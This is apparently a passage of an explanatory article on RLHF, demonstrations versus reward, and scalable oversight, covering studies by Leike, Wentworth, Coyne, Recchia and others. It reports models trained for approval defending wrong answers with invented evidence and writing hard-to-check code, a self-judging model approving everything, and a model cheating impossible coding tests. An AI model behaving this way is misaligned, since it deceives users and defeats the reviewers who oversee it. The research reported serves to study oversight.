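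The successful judge was a separate model with 20 billion parameters. When the researchers used a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge, training brought no improvement. When the model being trained also served as the judge, its IFEval score fell to 55.1% because it learned to approve almost everything. Self-judging, the method that gives the paper its title, reached only 77.02% even with safeguards.

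In November, Sagtani and Garg (2026) reported nearly the opposite result in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They built a benchmark of 1,877 artificial tasks in which a model must work out why an AI training run went wrong. A program grades the answers, with partial credit. On the hard tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.309 out of 1 at the start and 0.828 after SFT on 1,200 correct answers. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the score to 0.830. Reinforcement learning without SFT raised it only to 0.325.

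Before the full run, the researchers chose which kinds of hard task would be the main test. On those tasks, reinforcement learning added 0.22 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), so they could not detect a gain. On tasks with unfamiliar wording and settings, it added 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68).

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Dash and colleagues | Sagtani and Garg |
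|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, already at 73.89% | 3 billion parameters, at 0.309 out of 1 |
| Source of demonstrations | A 120-billion-parameter model | The program that generated the tasks |
| Source of reward | A 20-billion-parameter model with a checklist | A program with exact answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 500 steps, instead of SFT | 60 steps, mainly after SFT |

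The amount of training is one likely reason for the disagreement. Sagtani and Garg trained for 60 steps with 16 prompts each, or 960 prompts in all, fewer than their 1,200 training tasks. Their model wrote eight answers to each prompt, 7,680 in total, while Dash and colleagues' model wrote at least 128,000. Sagtani and Garg limit their conclusion to training at their scale and say that larger models or longer runs could change it.

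The model's initial ability also matters. Dash and colleagues' model could already follow most instructions, so some of its attempts at a prompt would often be better than others. Sagtani and Garg's model began with little idea of how to do the task. Demonstrations could show it directly, while reinforcement learning depended on the model first producing good answers itself. Scialom's corrections address this difficulty.

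SFT then left errors that reinforcement learning was poorly suited to fix. Both teams used an algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and favours those above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. After SFT, Sagtani and Garg's model had 160 hard tasks that it hadn't fully solved. On 95 of them, its three test answers got the same score, and it was mostly making the same mistake each time. The researchers consider this explanation probable but not proven, and expect reinforcement learning to add more where a model's errors vary between attempts.

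Their demonstrations also had no errors, because the program that created each problem already had its solution. Scialom's first objection to demonstrations is that people make mistakes when they write them. That objection doesn't apply when a developer can get thousands of perfect answers at almost no cost, and training a model to copy those answers is then hard to outperform.

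## When can people judge work they could not produce?

Sagtani and Garg had a program that could grade every answer. No program can grade the answers to most chatbot requests, so people have to judge them, and Scialom's argument then depends on people recognising good work that they could not have produced. That assumption seems safe for a haiku but much less safe for a diagnosis or a large piece of software.

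### How far Scialom went

A Latent Space host pointed out that RLHF came from the alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend. The host suggested that models were becoming better than people at "everything", and Scialom replied with the narrower claim about writing. Others have argued from the same premise that people could keep supervising models that surpass them, but Scialom did not claim this.

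In the same interview, Scialom said that public votes on the Arena leaderboard are a good guide to a model's tone and its handling of simple prompts, but that the public is not good at judging answers to complex ones. Voters on Arena write a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, and choose one. An early version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did about as well there as GPT-4, which surprised Scialom because he considered it clearly behind GPT-4 at code and reasoning.

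These voters were doing the task RLHF depends on, and their votes did not reflect a real difference in ability. Paid annotators with instructions may do better, but Scialom was also finding the work harder. During Llama 2's development, finding prompts by hand that exposed a model's faults had been much easier.

### Leike's case for evaluation

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, starts from the same premise as Scialom. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he listed "Evaluation is easier than generation" among five reasons for optimism and said this also applies to alignment research.

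In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike adds that AI can help with the evaluation. He imagines a model that writes an entire codebase. People would miss many of the bugs, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it. The reviewer must also judge the second model, but that should be easier than judging the codebase, and another assistant could help.

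In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) applied this to a plan for automating alignment research. A developer could pay researchers to demonstrate good research and train a model to imitate them. Leike expects a more capable model if the researchers instead evaluate the model's research, and a still more capable one if AI assistants help them evaluate it. Switching from demonstration to evaluation applies Scialom's argument for comparisons to science rather than chatbot answers.

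Leike doubted that ordinary RLHF would be enough once models became more capable than the people judging them. To imitate that situation, his team at OpenAI had small models label data and then trained larger models on those labels. On a range of language tasks, the larger models did noticeably better than the small models that supervised them. But when the task was to predict which answer people prefer, as a reward model does, the larger models did barely better. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but warned that people differ from small models.

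### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people are much worse at checking work than this plan requires. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) disagrees with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, who in Wentworth's reading believes that checking a solution is generally easy. Wentworth thinks that anyone who researched a household product in depth, such as a refrigerator or a desk chair, would usually find faults that the buyer had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work with similar hidden faults, but doesn't rule out that delegation could succeed.

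The discussion below the post contains a stronger example. A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part does. The product fails at launch. The worker who built one connector can't tell whether that part was at fault, even in hindsight, because finding out would be a large project. If each part had a 99% chance of being right, the product would work only 37% of the time, so its failure would be almost no evidence against the connector.

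One commenter replied that buyers have little time to choose a refrigerator and need one that improves their lives, not a perfect one. The commenter added that people gain enormously from relying on one another's work, and thought Wentworth was arguing against a stronger claim than Christiano's. Delegation can be worthwhile whenever checking takes less work than doing the job, even if checking is hard.

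Computer science has a clear case in which checking work is harder than producing it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. A supervisor can avoid this difficulty by rejecting any program too obscure to check, but only if the supervisor notices that it is obscure. Another commenter on Wentworth's post observed that the dangerous outputs are those a reviewer feels sure about and gets wrong. That commenter thought a good reviewer would rarely make this mistake and a well-designed system could tolerate a few such errors.

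Leike's bug-finding assistant only partly solves the problem of judging code. Once a reviewer confirms a bug, they know the code is faulty. But if the assistant finds no more bugs, the reviewer still has to decide whether to believe that none remain.

### A haiku, a diagnosis and a codebase

Scialom uses the haiku and the diagnosis to make the same point, but the quality of a haiku, unlike the accuracy of a diagnosis, depends partly on the reader's taste. Readers disagree, and may like a poem less on the tenth reading, but no laboratory test could prove that they preferred the wrong one. If they consistently choose a model's haiku over their own, the model writes better haiku than they do for readers like them.

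Which of two diagnoses is correct depends on the patient's illness, not on which one a doctor prefers. A doctor may choose the wrong diagnosis because it is more familiar or better explained. As with a majority vote, collecting more comparisons won't remove a misconception that most doctors share. A biopsy or the course of the illness can show who was right, but somebody has to collect that information. In the physician study that Scialom cited, the evaluators only read the answers.

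Approving a long technical work, such as a codebase or a safety analysis, is even harder, because one hidden error can ruin it. If a program contains ten serious errors and a reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all ten is only 35%. Yet the same reviewer would nearly always pick this program over one with twenty such errors.

RLHF could therefore keep improving a model's programs long after reviewers can no longer certify any of them. As in the earlier worked example, comparisons only need to be right more often than not, whereas a reviewer who approves a program has to be right about that program. Training also targets the errors that reviewers notice, so they will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

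### Whose standard?

What it means for a model to be "better than the annotators" depends on why the annotators' preferences count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne sets out three possible reasons: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the developers' judgement to more cases than the developers have time for. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A better answer is therefore one the developers would prefer, and they can overrule an annotator at will.

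When annotators' judgments serve as evidence, they help establish something that doesn't depend on what the developers want. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. A model could in principle be right about this when every annotator is wrong, but its win rate among those annotators couldn't show it, because the model would lose the comparisons they got wrong. The evidence can also concern what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive.

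When annotators have authority, they act as a kind of small legislature for the wider public, and their choice counts because they represent that public. Coyne recommends giving them this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed election. If annotators settle the standard themselves, a model can write answers that meet it better than theirs do, but it can't be more correct than they are about what the standard should be.

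Readers can judge Scialom's haiku just by knowing what they like, but annotators need medical knowledge to judge the diagnosis. Checking whether those annotators agree is useful, although it would miss a mistake they share. Coyne warns against using agreement as a test of quality when the aim is to learn what a whole community prefers, because disagreement may reflect real differences between people.

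A single vote for the more helpful answer mixes these standards. An annotator may choose a warm, clear answer that contains the wrong dose, and the reward model is then trained on one label that covers both tone and medical accuracy. Coyne recommends separating such qualities and choosing different annotators and instructions for each. That would cost more, and developers would have to decide how much each quality should count, but they already do so implicitly when they combine everything into one score.

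### Experiments on human judges

Early results on AI assistance were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques also helped them find flaws in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead.

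Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model: producing a good answer, telling good answers from bad ones, and explaining what is wrong with a bad one. Their results suggested that even large models could detect flaws that they could not or did not describe. This matters for Leike's proposal because a human reviewer can use only what the critic writes down.

Leike later described a harder test on code. People inserted bugs into a chatbot's programs and recorded what they had done, and the team used RLHF to train a critic to find such bugs. The critic missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT. The researchers then asked people to judge, without running the code, whether programs had passed a set of hidden tests. People with the critic did somewhat better on average, but the difference could have been chance, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'".

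In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how training a model for human approval affects people's ability to judge its answers. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long passage of text, or its solution to a programming problem, was correct. After RLHF, people accepted the models' answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

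On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried. The researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone. More time would probably have helped the judges, but paid annotators work under time pressure too.

Leike reported a similar effect in grade-school mathematics. As a model was trained only to get the right answer, people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging whether its solutions were correct. The team then tried a training game in which one model argued for correct solutions, another argued for incorrect ones, and a small model had to tell them apart. People's accuracy rose as this training went on, so developers can train models to give answers that people can check. But the resulting model solved fewer problems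 than ordinary reinforcement learning could have achieved.

The models in these studies are now far out of date, but later work has found weaknesses in the judges that better models won't remove. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each person answered four questions, asked a chatbot about them, and then answered again. Participants knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. On its own, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

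People's scores rose from 55% to 71% with the chatbot's help, but they would have scored 75% if they had accepted its original answers. In one version, people first read the model's arguments for both options. This produced no clear overall gain, but in an exploratory analysis, these people did better when the chatbot was wrong.

A second study gave people more time and better tools. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they showed the freelancers GPT-4's answer, then asked them to research the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. The two groups scored 73% and 74%, so the suggestions didn't help. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true of freelancers who could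 earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them got almost 90% right, more than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that people do better without GPT-4's answers, but the result makes it doubtful that those answers helped much.

Unlike Scialom's doctor, who is an expert, these participants were judging subjects they barely knew. They also had to say which answer was correct, whereas annotators usually say which they prefer. The experiments are closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, where the judge has less expertise than the model. An earlier study had found that people working with a chatbot could outperform both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that people had probably gained partly by answering what they already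 knew and accepting the model's answer for the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

### Making scarce expertise go further

Sometimes an expert can judge the work but has time to check only a small part of it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, have a weaker model do most of the grading. In the basic version of their method, a model trains against these grades until the expert's scores begin to fall, which is the over-optimisation described earlier. The expert then comments on new answers, the researchers use the comments to improve the grader, and training resumes. When they retrained the grader instead of changing its instructions, they retrained it at fixed intervals.

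The researchers tried this on two tasks without clear right answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for alignment research projects. To set an upper bound, they also trained each model with the expert scoring every answer, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The percentages show how much of the resulting improvement each method achieved with fewer expert judgements.

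| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model without improvements | 8% | 39% |
| Expert guidance added to its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained on the expert's written reasoning | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The written reasoning mattered. In the story task, when the researchers retrained the grader on the expert's scores alone, over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. A preference vote contains even less detail than a score, so comparisons with explanations may be more useful than the bare comparisons Scialom describes. Ye and Benton didn't test pairwise votes, however.

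The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model, Claude Opus, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. More fundamentally, they treat the expert's judgement as the truth, so although their method can get much more use out of good judgement, it will spread the expert's mistakes just as efficiently.

### When the parts also need judgement

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers work that even experts judge unreliably. Like Scialom, the paper treats writing as a favourable case, because people can give a reliable training signal even without an exact standard. It puts much of alignment research in a different category, where human judgement is systematically flawed and approval is therefore poor evidence of correctness.

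Many proposals for scalable oversight split a hard judgement into easier ones. Suppose developers want to know whether their next model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They might run several experiments and ask reviewers to check each one separately. A reviewer can confirm that the code ran and that the figures are right. But someone must also decide how much an experiment on a small, artificially misaligned model reveals about the next model, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question.

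The answers then have to be combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is safe. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten will mislead only about six times in a million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, they will all mislead 30% of the time. Reviewers could check every paper competently and still be far too confident that the model is safe. This is more likely when AIs do the research, because copies of a model share the same training and may make the same mistakes.

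Human scientists also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, and later experiments often correct them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They also expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to spot, since training for human approval favours work that looks right to reviewers.

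Their argument is mainly conceptual, and many of the faults they cite in current models are still fairly easy to catch. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. They think splitting work up is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of alignment research.
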